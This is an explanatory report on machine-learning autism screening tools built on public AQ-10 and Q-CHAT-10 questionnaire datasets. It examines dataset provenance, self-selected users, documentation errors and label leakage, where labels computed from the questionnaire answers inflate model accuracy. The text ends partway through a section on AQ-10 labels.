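# Machine-learning autism screening tools built on small questionnaire datasets: what can go wrong and how it is checked

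## How autism is screened for and diagnosed, and where a classifier comes in

Machine-learning tools for autism screening estimate whether someone may be autistic, usually from the answers to a ten-question form and a few personal details. Many published versions report accuracy above 95%, and some come close to 100%. In the public datasets behind much of this work, the "autism" label on each record comes from the score on the form, not from a clinical diagnosis. Because the program receives the answers that make up that score, it can reach such accuracy without having learned to recognise autism.

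In *Label leakage unmasked*, Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) measured how much this matters by training a range of models on 7,129 records from two such datasets. When the inputs included the questionnaire score, every model except a deliberately naive baseline ranked the positive records above the negative ones almost without error. When they removed the questionnaire and left only age, sex, family history and jaundice at birth, the best model scored 0.766, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A separate audit, *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, traced another screening system's reported accuracy of 0.999 to five places where information about the right answer had leaked into the model.

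### What a diagnosis involves

Autism is a lifelong condition that affects how a person communicates, relates to others and perceives the world. Autistic people often have intense, narrow interests, and many find change hard. Weir, Allison and Baron-Cohen (2020), in *Autism in children*, describe a preference for precise, factual information and for predictability. They add that busy social occasions or strong sensory stimulation can overwhelm an autistic person, and that small changes to the surroundings can ease the distress considerably. Autism varies greatly from person to person, and clinicians have no reliable blood test or scan for it, so they have to judge from past and present behaviour.

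Many clinicians diagnose autism using the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Its criteria require lasting difficulties in all three areas of social communication: the give and take of conversation, non-verbal communication such as eye contact and gesture, and making and keeping relationships. The person must also show at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually intense interests, and unusual reactions to sounds, textures or other sensations. The signs must go back to early childhood, even if nobody noticed them then, and must cause real difficulty in daily life. Intellectual disability or general developmental delay must not explain them better.

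A short questionnaire about current habits cannot establish most of that, so clinicians take a developmental history and usually add one or both of two standard assessments. The Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised (ADI-R) is a structured interview with a parent or other carer about the person's early years. The Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, now in its second edition (ADOS-2), is a session of activities and conversation in which a trained examiner gives the person chances to interact socially and scores what they do.

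*Predicting the diagnosis of autism in adults using the Autism-Spectrum Quotient* (Ashwood, Gillan and colleagues, 2016) describes how a national clinic at the Maudsley Hospital in London diagnosed adults. Staff began with the ADI-R interview if a parent or carer was alive and willing and the patient agreed. If they could not hold the interview, or it left the diagnosis unclear, they used an earlier edition of the ADOS observation. A team of psychiatrists, psychologists, specialist nurses and researchers then met and agreed on a diagnosis. Of 476 adults, 305 had the interview, 210 had the observation and only 40 had both. Among those 40, who were the more complex cases, the two scores correlated weakly (r = 0.29).

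Assessments of toddlers are similar. Sturner, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *Autism screening at 18 months of age*, used the toddler version of the ADOS-2, a general developmental test and a history from the parent. Experienced evaluators, who did not know the child's score on any screening form, then judged whether the child met the DSM-5 criteria. The ADOS-2 score helped but was not decisive on its own, as totals ranged from 9 to 24 among children who received a diagnosis and from 0 to 17 among those who did not. Although it depends partly on judgement, this kind of assessment is the reference standard for autism, meaning the best available way of establishing who has the condition.

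### What screening is for

Screening is a quick, inexpensive check to identify people who should be offered a full assessment. USC Chan's *Autism screening guide* (2026) lists the M-CHAT-R/F, a widely used toddler questionnaire, as free, with 20 items that take five to ten minutes to complete and require no training. A positive result leads to a referral and should never be treated as a diagnosis.

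Allison, Auyeung and Baron-Cohen (2012), in *Toward Brief “Red Flags” for Autism Screening*, warned that screening errors can cause distress after a false positive, delay help after a false negative, and add to the load on diagnostic services. Partly for these reasons, they did not propose their short questionnaires for screening whole populations, which they doubted would ever be practical for autism. They intended them for a family doctor, social worker or nursery worker who is already concerned about someone and must decide whether to refer that person.

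In the United States, Sturner and colleagues note, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommend screening every child at 18 and 24 months, although the US Preventive Services Task Force wanted more data before doing so. A tool that works well as a referral aid may work badly for screening every toddler, so it matters which use the developer intends.

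### The AQ-10 and the Q-CHAT-10

Nearly all the data used to build these tools come from two questionnaires. The AQ-10, the ten-item Autism-Spectrum Quotient, has versions for adults, adolescents and children. Adults complete it themselves, while parents complete it for adolescents aged 12 to 15 and children aged 4 to 11. The Q-CHAT-10, the ten-item Quantitative Checklist for Autism in Toddlers, is completed by a parent or carer.

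Each AQ-10 item is a statement with four possible responses, from "definitely agree" to "definitely disagree". On the adult form, Cambridge University's *AQ-10* (2012), the first item is "I often notice small sounds when others do not", and either degree of agreement scores 1. The third is "I find it easy to do more than one thing at once", and either degree of disagreement scores 1. Four items score for agreement and six for disagreement. The professional should consider a referral if the total is 6 or more. No item on the adult form covers childhood or how much difficulty the traits cause, though a diagnosis depends on both.

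The versions for children and adolescents, both published by Cambridge University in 2012, keep the cut-off but change some of the items. Item 8 on the *AQ10 Child* is about whether the child enjoyed pretend games in preschool, and disagreeing scores a point. Item 8 on the *AQ10 Adolescent* is about difficulty imagining being someone else, and agreeing scores a point. A column headed "A8" therefore means different things for different age groups, which matters when someone pools the files.

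The Q-CHAT-10 has ten questions, such as "Does your child look at you when you call his/her name?", each with five graded answers. Sollis, Wall and Washington (2025), in *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, describe how each answer is converted to 0 or 1. For the first nine questions, "sometimes", "rarely" or "never" becomes 1 and anything more frequent becomes 0. A toddler who sometimes points things out to a parent therefore gets the same mark on that question as one who never does. For the tenth, about staring at nothing for no apparent purpose, "always", "usually" or "sometimes" becomes 1. Allison and colleagues gave the cut-point simply as 3; the rule in general use, and in the datasets, is a score of 4 or more.

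A copy of the adult AQ-10 from Health Education England (2022) gives the threshold for referral as "more than 6" instead of the original form's 6 or more, so a person who scores exactly 6 would not qualify. *The importance of using an optimal cutoff value* (2025) identifies the same one-point error in guidelines from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England. The review found that 6 or more was the better cut-off when checked against clinical diagnosis, and that moving it by one point could change the size and statistical significance of research results.

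### Where the ten items came from

Allison and colleagues started from longer questionnaires, the 50-item AQ and the 25-item Q-CHAT, which take about ten minutes to fill in, when the average appointment with a British family doctor lasted 11 minutes. They gathered 1,169 people with a diagnosis (449 adults, 162 adolescents, 432 children and 126 toddlers) and about 3,000 controls without one. The diagnosed group came from a research centre's register of volunteers, who reported who had made the diagnosis, where and when. The controls came from several places, including a website for research volunteers and a large study of schoolchildren.

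The researchers split each age group at random into two halves. In one half, they calculated a discrimination index for every item, which is the proportion of autistic participants who scored 1 on it minus the proportion of controls who did. If 80% of the autistic group and 30% of the controls scored 1 on an item, its index would be 0.5. The 50-item AQ has five subscales (attention to detail, attention switching, communication, imagination and social skill), and they kept the two items with the highest index from each. For the Q-CHAT, they kept the ten items with the highest index overall. They then tested the short forms on the other half, which they had not used to choose the items.

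For the adult AQ-10 that second half held 225 autistic volunteers and 419 controls.

| AQ-10 score | Autistic volunteers | Controls | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 or more (flagged) | 197 | 36 | 233 |
| 5 or less (cleared) | 28 | 383 | 411 |
| Total | 225 | 419 | 644 |

Four standard measures describe a result like this:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags: 197 of 225, or 0.88.
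- **Specificity** is the share of people without it whom the test clears: 383 of 419, or 0.91.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 197 of 233, or 0.85. It drops when autism is rarer among the people who take the test.
- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen autistic person scores higher than a randomly chosen control, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The adult AQ-10 reached 0.951.

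A higher cut-off would correctly rule out more of the controls but miss more of the autistic volunteers. Sensitivity and specificity therefore describe performance at one cut-off, while the AUC summarizes it across all cut-offs.

The other versions did as well or better, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.93 and 0.95 for adolescents, 0.95 and 0.97 for children, and 0.91 and 0.89 for toddlers. Dropping four-fifths of the adult items seemed to make little difference, since the full 50-item form had an AUC of 0.959. *An evaluation of the AQ-10 as a brief screening instrument* (2013) also found that the short and long forms performed almost equally well in another 149 autistic adults and 134 controls.

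These figures are good, but they come from an easy comparison. The autistic participants had been diagnosed before they or their parents filled in the form, and Allison and colleagues acknowledge that knowing about autism may have influenced the answers. Nine in ten of the autistic adults had a diagnosis of Asperger syndrome, so the sample provides little evidence about autistic adults with learning disabilities. Among the toddlers, the diagnosed children were about 35 months old on average and the controls about 21 months, when signs of autism are often still emerging. The controls were mostly people whom nobody suspected of being autistic, whereas a clinic has to distinguish autistic people from others who resemble them. In the Maudsley clinic, the AQ-10 predicted the diagnosis no better than chance.

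### What a classifier does

A classifier is a rule that turns a set of inputs into a category. The AQ-10 with its cut-off is already a classifier, because it involves adding ten numbers and comparing the total with 6. In machine learning, a program rather than a person works out the rule, using examples that each pair some inputs with a label.

Sollis and colleagues built typical models. Each takes the ten Q-CHAT-10 answers, coded as 0 or 1, along with the child's sex, age in months and family history of developmental disorder. It produces a probability, which a threshold converts to "positive" or "negative". The researchers tried thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3; the lower one flags more children. Their simplest method was a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that the program picks because they separate the labels well. Their best performer, XGBoost, builds many trees in sequence, each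 correcting errors made by the earlier ones.

A flexible model can memorise its examples, so developers fit it to one part of the data, the training set, and measure its performance on the rest, the test set. When records are scarce, they often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Sollis and colleagues had 1,054 toddler records from New Zealand, so each round used 843 for training and 211 for testing.

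This procedure catches memorising but not bad labels, because the held-back records were labelled in the same way as the rest. If every label was based on whether the score was above 3, a model that learns to add up the ten answers will get a perfect test result, but that result only measures agreement with those labels. Sollis and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the questionnaire's result from its own items is circular. They accept this because they wanted to know how few questions could reproduce the full score, and they then tested their models against clinical diagnoses.

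### Why people want faster screening

Autism is common enough to create real demand for screening. Sollis and colleagues put prevalence at 1 in 31 among eight-year-olds in the United States in 2022, and at about 1 in 100 children worldwide, which they think is probably too low. The American figure has risen quickly from the 1 in 54 that Sturner and colleagues cited in early 2022. *Rising Prevalence of Autism Linked to Detection, Not True Epidemic* (Psychiatric News, 2026) attributes the rise in prevalence estimates, from 0.07% in 1970 to more than 3%, to better detection. It describes research in which the rate of new cases held steady across 12 consecutive birth cohorts.

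Services have not kept up with demand. In England, 294,792 people had an open referral for suspected autism in June 2026, 15% more than a year earlier, according to the National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times* (2026). The 15% figure is uncertain because at least one large trust sent in no data for part of 2025. NHS England (2026) reported that 89.7% of the referrals open in March had been open for at least 13 weeks, the longest wait that NICE recommends. The average wait had passed 16 months by autumn 2025, according to the National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times November 2025* (2025). The official waiting times understate the delay because NHS England (2026) counts from referral to the first appointment a person attends, rather than to diagnosis.

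Family doctors also want help deciding whom to refer. Allison and colleagues cite a National Audit Office survey in which 80% of family doctors said they needed guidance on identifying patients who might be autistic. NICE's *Autism spectrum quotient (AQ-10) test* (2012) recommends the AQ-10 for that purpose, for adults with possible autism who do not have a moderate or severe learning disability.

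The benefit of adding a classifier is less clear. The paper form takes only a few minutes and anyone can add up ten marks, so speed alone is a weak reason to use one. A model could help by getting the same result from fewer questions, or by sorting people more accurately than the total score does. But even a flawless tool used before assessment could have spared staff at the Maudsley clinic only about a quarter of their assessments, because 73% of the adults there received an autism diagnosis. A classifier might help more among people nobody has yet thought to refer, but that is closer to population screening, for which Allison and colleagues had no evidence.

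Relying on such a tool requires assurance, which means enough evidence and argument to justify relying on it for a stated use. The use has to be stated first because it determines what evidence is needed. Helping a doctor decide about an adult who already suspects they are autistic, checking every toddler in a district, and reordering a waiting list each call for different evidence. Ben Ammar and Karamti ask for four things from a screening model. Its labels should record a clinical outcome, not the result of applying a rule to the model's own inputs. Its predicted probabilities should match how often the outcome occurs. It should work about equally well for different groups of people, and its developers should state what it must not be used for.

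## Where the questionnaire data come from

Most public autism screening records come from ASDTests, a free phone app launched in 2017 by Fadi Thabtah, a computing researcher at the Manukau Institute of Technology in New Zealand. The app offers the Q-CHAT-10 and all three versions of the AQ-10.

### How the app makes a record

*A machine learning autism classification based on logistic regression analysis* (Thabtah, Abdelhamid and Peebles, 2019) describes how a phone app collects the data. The user picks an age group and answers ten questions, one to a screen, each with a picture. Before submitting, they read a notice about the research and can choose whether to contribute their data. The app then adds up the score. It advises adults who score 6 or more to consider seeing a medical specialist, and shows adults who score 5 the message "no autistic traits are found". It then stores the answers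 with a "YES" or "NO" label, which it assigns from the score.

The app departs from the published forms in two ways. Desideri, Pérez-Fuster and Herrera (2021) report in *Information and Communication Technologies to Support Early Screening of Autism Spectrum Disorder* that the app's adolescent group runs from ages 12 to 16, a year beyond the range of the AQ-10 for adolescents. That form is also meant for parents, with items that begin "S/he", but 99 of the 249 adolescents in Thabtah and colleagues' sample answered for themselves, while 103 had a parent answer. Allison and colleagues measured the form's accuracy on parents' answers, so their figures may not hold for the self-reports.

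### The public files

In December 2017, Thabtah donated three files to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a free public library of datasets. *Autism Screening Adult* (2017) has 704 records, *Autistic Spectrum Disorder Screening Data for Children* (2017) has 292, and *Autistic Spectrum Disorder Screening Data for Adolescent* (2017) has 104. A toddler file with 1,054 records appeared on the data-sharing site Kaggle in 2018, and a later Kaggle release has 6,075 records of children, adolescents and adults.

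Two more toddler datasets are unrelated to the app. *Deep transfer learning and explainable AI framework for autism spectrum disorder detection* reports that the Saudi data came from an Arabic Q-CHAT-10 on Google Forms, which asked for the child's region and whether a parent or guardian was answering. The Polish dataset, *Q-CHAT scores of Polish toddlers with autism spectrum disorders* (Niedźwiecka, Pisula and Domasiewicz, 2020), contains answers to the full 25-item Q-CHAT and is the only dataset here whose labels record a diagnosis.

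| Dataset | Records | Age | Who answered | Recruitment | Share positive | Source of the label |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---:|---|
| UCI adults | 704 | 17 and over | Mostly the person | Chose to use the app | 32%* | Score |
| UCI adolescents | 104 | 12–16 | Parent or the person | Chose to use the app | 51%* | Score |
| UCI children | 292 | 4–11 | Form meant for parents | Chose to use the app | about 60%* | Score |
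| App toddlers | 1,054 | 12–36 months | Mostly family, some others | Chose to use the app | 69% | Score |
| Later Kaggle release | 6,075 | Child to adult | Column missing | Not documented | 30% | Score, with exceptions |
| Saudi toddlers | 506 | 12–36 months | Parent or guardian | Online form, otherwise unknown | 67% | Score |
| Polish toddlers | 252 | 21 months on average | Parent | Diagnostic centres and charities | 54% | Clinical diagnosis |

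The starred shares come from larger samples collected with the same app. The adult and adolescent shares come from Thabtah and colleagues' samples of 1,118 and 249 records, respectively. The share for children comes from a merged file of 2,514 records that Singh, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) built for *ASD-Bench*, which compares 17 versions of machine-learning models.

The Polish percentage means something different from the others because the researchers recruited one group of toddlers with a diagnosis and another without, and so set the proportion themselves.

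### What nobody knows about the users

The app had a box for the user's reason for taking the test, but more than 98% of the adults and adolescents left it blank. Of the 15 sample records that Thabtah and colleagues print, only three have an entry: "Check ASD", "Check autism" and "Becaz". The public adult file omits the column. The records therefore rarely show whether a user was an adult who had long suspected they were autistic, a parent whose child's nursery had raised a concern, or a student trying out an app.

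The files offer no way to check whether the answers were truthful or how often one person answered. One column records whether the user had used a screening app before, but the records are anonymous, so a "yes" cannot be linked to an earlier entry. Some records are identical, and these can distort a model's test results. They might come from one person answering twice, two people giving the same answers, or someone copying the file.

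Most importantly, no column records whether the person had an autism diagnosis or later had an assessment. The adult file has a yes-or-no column headed "austim". According to the field list in Thabtah's *Autistic Spectrum Disorder Screening Data for Adult* (2022), a copy on the data-sharing site OpenML, this column refers to an immediate family member with a pervasive developmental disorder (an older term that covers autism) rather than the person's own diagnosis.

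The file also omits the language of the questionnaire, so a researcher cannot check whether a translated question worked differently from the English one. The app was available in at least ten languages, and the adults in the UCI file lived in 67 countries.

### Why 69% positive means the toddlers are not typical

Ben Ammar and Karamti counted 728 positive screens among the 1,054 toddlers, far more than a random sample would produce. If 1 in 31 were autistic, the American figure for eight-year-olds, about 34 of the toddlers would be autistic and 1,020 would not. With the sensitivity of 0.91 and specificity of 0.89 that Allison and colleagues reported, the Q-CHAT-10 would flag 31 of the first group and 112 of the second, a total of 143 (14%).

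A much less accurate questionnaire could produce the same result, but even if it caught all 34 autistic toddlers, it would also have to flag 694 of the 1,020 non-autistic ones, a specificity of only 0.32. If the published accuracy held, about 73% of the toddlers would have to be autistic, the proportion the Maudsley clinic found among adults referred to it. Neither is plausible for toddlers in general. The most likely explanation is self-selection, meaning that parents who were already worried were more likely to download an autism app.

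Parents' worry about autism goes with higher scores, even among children without a diagnosis. Niedźwiecka and Pisula (2022), in *Symptoms of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, gave the full Q-CHAT to the parents of 1,024 Polish toddlers without a confirmed diagnosis. The 252 toddlers whose parents had reported autism-related concerns scored about 11 points higher than typically developing children, on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 13.1). Their average was 40, just above the cut-off of 39 proposed for the British version. These families were at an early stage of the diagnostic process, so some of the children probably were autistic. In the app data, there is no way to tell such children from those whose parents were worried for other reasons.

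The Saudi figure is almost the same, at 67%, but this does not confirm that such a high rate is normal, because parents may have chosen to fill in that form for similar reasons. Sollis and colleagues see the high rates in both datasets as a sign that neither represents the general population.

The adult data have a milder form of the same problem. Thabtah and colleagues thought it appropriate that 68.3% of their adults screened negative, since most people are not autistic. But 32% still screened positive, whereas only 9% of Allison and colleagues' adult controls scored 6 or more.

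If a tool is meant for worried parents who look for an app, data from such self-selected families may suit it better than a random sample would. The data become a problem when a developer uses them to train a tool and then offers it for checking every toddler, because the mix of children will be very different.

### Missing fields and errors

In the UCI adult file, 95 people have no entry for ethnicity or for who answered the questions, and two have no age. *autism-adult-data* (2021), another OpenML copy, lists 192 missing values in 95 records, so all the gaps are in the same 13% of records. Thabtah and colleagues treated missing values as a separate category. A model can then learn from whether someone skipped a question, and skipping may have more to do with how carefully they used the app than with autism.

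The child file has 90 missing values across age, ethnicity and respondent. *Comparison of classification algorithms for predicting autistic spectrum disorder using WEKA modeler* reports this as 30.82%, the number of missing values divided by the number of children. The share of children with an incomplete record will be lower if, as in the adult file, some records are missing more than one value.

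The 6,075-record release is worse in this respect, since Ben Ammar and Karamti found no column for ethnicity or for who answered the questionnaire. Researchers therefore can't use it to test whether a model works equally well across ethnic groups, or to separate people who answered for themselves from those whose parents answered.

The children in Singh and colleagues' merged file are listed as aged 1 to 11, but the child AQ-10 starts at age 4. Either some ages are wrong or the file includes toddlers' answers to another questionnaire. The paper also gives two totals for its adults, 736 and 148. The smaller is probably the size of the test set, since the researchers held back a fifth of the records and a fifth of 736 is about 147.

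Thabtah and colleagues say that they corrected users' typing errors, but not which ones. They also describe the coding of the answers in two incompatible ways. In one passage, a 1 means that the answer scored a point on the published form; in another, it means that the person agreed with the statement. The two versions conflict on six of the ten adult items. Anyone with the file can check which is right by comparing the sum of the ten columns with the stored score. High accuracy would not reveal that the wrong version had been used, because logistic regression, their method, can give an item a negative weight and fit either version equally well.

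Other researchers also make errors when they describe the data. Sollis and colleagues call the app's toddler records New Zealand data, probably because Thabtah worked there, but the app's adult and adolescent users lived mainly in the United States and the United Kingdom. The paper's citation for the toddler data leads to the UCI file of 292 older children, who answered a different questionnaire, and the link in its data statement is a placeholder.

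The Polish dataset has a smaller flaw. Its description gives a total of 252 toddlers, but the two groups, 135 with a diagnosis and 118 without, add up to 253. It also describes the diagnoses only as "community-based", while Sollis and colleagues report that clinicians confirmed them with the ADOS-2, the ADI-R and the DSM-5 criteria. Both may be correct, but the public page does not show which child had which assessment.

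### How a record loses its history

An adult who scored 6 on the app in 2017, with one point for agreeing that they notice small sounds, would have been advised to consider seeing a specialist. Thabtah and colleagues state that "YES" in such a record means the person needs further assessment.

In the UCI file, the record has a 1 under "A1_Score" and "YES" under "Class/ASD". A separate Word document explains the columns, so anyone who copies only the data loses the explanation. The 2021 copy on OpenML keeps the introductory paragraph but omits the field descriptions and Thabtah's name. It also replaces the original licence, which requires users to credit the source, with a public-domain notice that does not.

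*Early diagnosis of autism across developmental stages* merges the three UCI files because their columns match. It describes a score of 6 as an "affirmative diagnosis" of autism, although the label originally meant that the person should see a specialist. The Autism Research Centre, the Cambridge group that developed the AQ, warns users that no single score on any of its tests indicates that someone is autistic.

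The record of which questionnaire was used can also be lost. *Unified Autism Screening Dataset (Toddler–Adolescent–Adult)* (Abbadi, 2025) describes a merged file of toddler, adolescent and adult records as Q-CHAT data, although the Q-CHAT is for toddlers. If our adult's record were in that file, a researcher who trusted the description would read the 1 in the first column as a failure to look up reliably when called by name. Nothing in the file would show that the 1 came from the question about small sounds.

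### The wrong questions in ASD-Bench

*ASD-Bench* contains a more serious error of this kind. Singh and colleagues combined the UCI files with a second dataset that they credit to the University of Arkansas, although they note that both came from Thabtah's app. They explain which traits their models relied on using a printed list of the ten AQ-10 questions that does not match the official forms. The table below compares their list, in shortened wording, with Cambridge University's adult form and the Autism Research Centre's *AQ-10 for children aged 4-11* and *AQ-10 (Adolescent Version)* (2012).

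| Column | *ASD-Bench* | Official adult form | Official child form | Official adolescent form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Prefers doing things the same way | Notices small sounds | Notices small sounds | Notices patterns |
| A2 | Finds small talk hard | Sees the whole picture | Sees the whole picture | Sees the whole picture |
| A3 | Prefers a party to a museum | Does several things at once | Follows several conversations | Follows several conversations |
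| A4 | Upset if routine is disrupted | Switches back after interruption | Moves easily between activities | Switches back after interruption |
| A5 | Notices patterns | Reads between the lines | Cannot keep a conversation going | Cannot keep a conversation going |
| A6 | Cannot keep a conversation going | Can tell if a listener is bored | Good at chit-chat | Good at chit-chat |
| A7 | Struggles with characters' intentions | Struggles with characters' intentions | Struggles with characters' intentions | Enjoyed pretend play |
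| A8 | Reads faces easily | Collects information on categories | Enjoyed pretend play in preschool | Struggles to imagine being someone else |
| A9 | Enjoys chit-chat | Reads faces easily | Reads faces easily | Finds social situations easy |
| A10 | Understands others' thoughts easily | Struggles with people's intentions | Finds making friends hard | Finds making friends hard |

Only question A7 matches the adult and child forms, and no question matches the adolescent form. Several of the other questions resemble items in the full 50-item version, the Autism Research Centre's *The Adolescent Autism Spectrum Quotient (AQ)*, such as item 17 on enjoying chit-chat and item 23 on noticing patterns.

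The app very likely used the same questions as the official forms, because in both the forms and Thabtah and colleagues' own key, A9 for adults is about reading faces and A5 for adolescents is about not knowing how to keep a conversation going.

The mistake undermines the paper's main claim about traits. In the children's data, A9 was the most important column overall and ranked first in 11 of the 17 models. Singh and colleagues thought it recorded answers to the question about chit-chat, and concluded that social motivation was the main early marker of autism. Among adolescents, A5 ranked first and A9 fell to eighth. Singh and colleagues interpreted this as a shift from social traits to noticing patterns, and suggested that teenagers might be learning to mask their social difficulties.

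On the official forms, the leading item for children is about reading faces, and the leading item for adolescents is about keeping a conversation going. Both are social, so the apparent shift away from social traits disappears. The fall in A9 is not evidence of development either, because A9 is a different question on the adolescent form.

The models' accuracy is unaffected because their input contains only ones and zeros, not the wording of the questions. But even with the right questions, the rankings would mainly show which items help predict the questionnaire's own result. Singh and colleagues caution that their labels come from the questionnaire.

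The list could do more harm if someone used it to build a tool. Sollis and colleagues suggest that developers could design cameras or other sensors around the behaviours that drive a model's predictions. A developer who relied on *ASD-Bench* might measure whether a child likes small talk when the data were about reading faces. The list also gives the wrong scoring direction for six of the ten adult items. Anyone who applied that scoring to the official adult form would give 4 points to a person who should score 10 and clear them, and would give 6 points to a person who should score 0 and refer them.

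### The case for open data

These faults are visible because Thabtah made the data public. *The DREAM Dataset*, which describes recordings from robot-assisted autism therapy, singles out ASDTests as an app with partly shared data and published research about it, which several similar apps lacked. A company that trained a model on private questionnaire scores could make the same mistakes, and outsiders would not be able to find them.

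The later audits also depended on open files. Ben Ammar and Karamti could compare every label with its score. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* called two questionnaire benchmarks "label-tautological", meaning the label only restates the answers. Sollis and colleagues could test their models on the diagnosed Polish toddlers without recruiting families themselves.

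A free, tidy file with a column called "Class/ASD" is easy to misuse. The UCI page for the adult data has had more than 24,000 views, but readers have to open an attachment to find out what the columns mean. Explaining the columns on the page itself and stating that the label is a screening score would remove much of the risk without restricting access.

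## Labels computed from the questionnaire answers

A toddler's record in the app data holds ten answers, each coded 0 or 1, and a label. If the answers are x₁ to x₁₀ and their sum is s, the label y follows from a cut-off c:

y = 1 if s ≥ c, and y = 0 if s < c.

The value of c is 4 for the Q-CHAT-10 and 6 for the AQ-10 as published. The calculation uses only the ten answers, not the child's age, the family history or any clinician's opinion. The result is a rule-derived label, a training label that a fixed rule computes from the same answers the model receives.

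### How a model relearns the rule

Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If every Q-CHAT-10 answer has a weight of 10 and the constant is −35, the formula becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(s − 3.5))).

At a score of 3, the exponential is exp(5), or about 148, so p is 1/149, or 0.7%. At a score of 4, it is exp(−5), or about 0.007, and p is 99.3%. With a threshold of 50%, this model gives the correct label for all 1,024 possible combinations of ten answers. Larger weights would push the probabilities closer to 0 and 1 without changing any label.

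The model can separate the labels perfectly even if the weights are not exactly equal, as long as the four smallest add up to more than the three largest. Any four points then outweigh any three. This is always true if every weight is less than a seventh (14%) above or below some common value.

Decision trees have more trouble with a sum, because they test one answer at a time. A toddler's label is certain only once the tree has reached four 1s or seven 0s. Since 330 different sequences of answers lead to one of those counts, a tree that reproduces the rule exactly needs 330 end points, or about one for every three toddlers in the file. Methods that combine many trees, such as XGBoost, can therefore do slightly worse on these data than plain logistic regression.

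Hossain, Kabir and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Autism Spectrum Disorder using Machine Learning*, compared 25 classification methods on the toddler, child, adolescent and adult files. They deleted the stored score because an algorithm could read the outcome directly from it. Baadel, Thabtah and Lu (2020), in *A clustering approach for autistic trait classification*, also deleted it, to avoid overfitting. Both teams kept the ten answers, so a model could still calculate the score by adding them up.

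A support vector machine performed best in Hossain and colleagues' comparison. In its basic form, this method compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so it should be expected to perform best when the labels were also produced by comparing a sum with a threshold.

This problem is called label leakage, which means that the inputs include information that determines the label or was used to make it. Ben Ammar and Karamti cite a survey that found various kinds of data leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. They also point out that any questionnaire with a cut-off can cause the same problem, including the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety.

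### What the CLEAR-RD audit found

The first step in Ben Ammar and Karamti's audit procedure, CLEAR-RD, is to compare the labels with the rule suspected of producing them. In the toddler file, all 728 children who scored above 3 have a positive label and the other 326 have a negative one, so the rule matches the label in all 1,054 records.

They then merged the toddlers' records with those of the 6,075 older people in the later Kaggle release and tested 16 models with five-fold cross-validation, giving them less information each time. "Personal details" in the table below means age, age group, sex, jaundice at birth and family history of autism.

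| What the model received | Records | AUC |
|---|---|---:|
| Score, ten answers and personal details | All 7,129 | 1.000 |
| Ten answers and personal details | All 7,129 | 0.946 |
| Personal details only | All 7,129 | 0.766 |
| Personal details without age group | All 7,129 | 0.694 |
| Personal details without age or age group | All 7,129 | 0.536 |
| Personal details only | 1,054 toddlers | 0.615 |
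| Personal details only | 6,075 older people | 0.733 |

More powerful models did not help once the questionnaire answers were removed. Using only personal details, the best deep neural network scored 0.727, while gradient boosting, the type of method that includes XGBoost, scored 0.766. The available information was the limit, since age and sex are weak predictors of how someone answered the ten questions.

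Even 0.766 overstates performance, because 69% of the toddlers screened positive, compared with 30% of the older people, and a model can exploit that difference by detecting which file a record came from. Toddlers make up 29% of the positive records and 7% of the negative ones, so a model given only whether someone was a toddler would have an AUC of about 0.61. Ben Ammar and Karamti ran the last four tests in the table because they recognised this problem.

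The 0.733 for older people is probably affected by the problem too, although they treat it as unaffected. That group mixes children, adolescents and adults, who were given different versions of the AQ-10, often with different people answering. In Singh and colleagues' merged data, which came from the same app, about 60% of children and 53% of adolescents screened positive, but only 26% of adults. A model could therefore still use age to infer which form someone had filled in. The figure for toddlers, 0.615, is the safest estimate of what personal details add.

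All of these figures measure how well a model predicts a questionnaire result, not how well it detects autism. This is true even when the questionnaire answers are removed from the model's inputs, because the label is still computed from them. An AUC of 0.615 means that age, sex, jaundice and family history are poor predictors of a toddler's Q-CHAT-10 result, but they might predict a diagnosis better or worse.

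### Perfect scores on the adult data

In *ASD-Bench*, Singh and colleagues tested 17 models that kept the questionnaire answers as inputs. On the adults held back for testing, 10 of the models had an F1 score and an AUC of 1.000. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and it reaches 1.000 only if a model misses nobody and raises no false alarms.

Logistic regression was one of the ten, even with its default settings. Some more complex models did worse. The random forest, which averages the votes of many trees, scored 0.961, and XGBoost with default settings scored 0.962. We would expect this pattern if the labels came from a simple sum of the answers, but it would be strange if the models were detecting subtle signs of autism.

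The rule used to compute the labels is enough to explain the perfect scores, and a test set of 10,000 adults labelled in the same way would probably produce them again. Singh and colleagues suspect that the scores reflect a lack of variety in the data and a test set of only 148 adults. A small test set does make a perfect score easier to reach by luck.

The rule also complicates Singh and colleagues' robustness test. They changed some of the inputs, for example by flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers at random, and measured how far accuracy fell. Several models with perfect scores on adults did badly, which they took as a sign of brittle decision boundaries. But if the test flips a 1 to 0 for an adult whose score is exactly at the cut-off, the rule now gives "No" while the label stays "Yes", so a model that applies the rule perfectly is marked wrong. The fall in accuracy therefore depends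 partly on how many adults scored close to the cut-off.

The study's calibration results have the same limitation. They are meant to show whether the predicted probabilities can be trusted, but they too compare the models' predictions with the questionnaire's result.

### The AQ-10 labels that do not fit

The AQ-10 labels are less tidy than the toddlers'. Ben Ammar and Karamti compared them with the published cut-off of 6:

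| AQ-10 score | Labelled "Yes" | Labelled "No" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 or more | 1,804 | 1,076 | 2,880 |
| 5 or less | 0 | 3,195 | 3,195 |
| Total | 1,804 | 4,271 | 6,075 |

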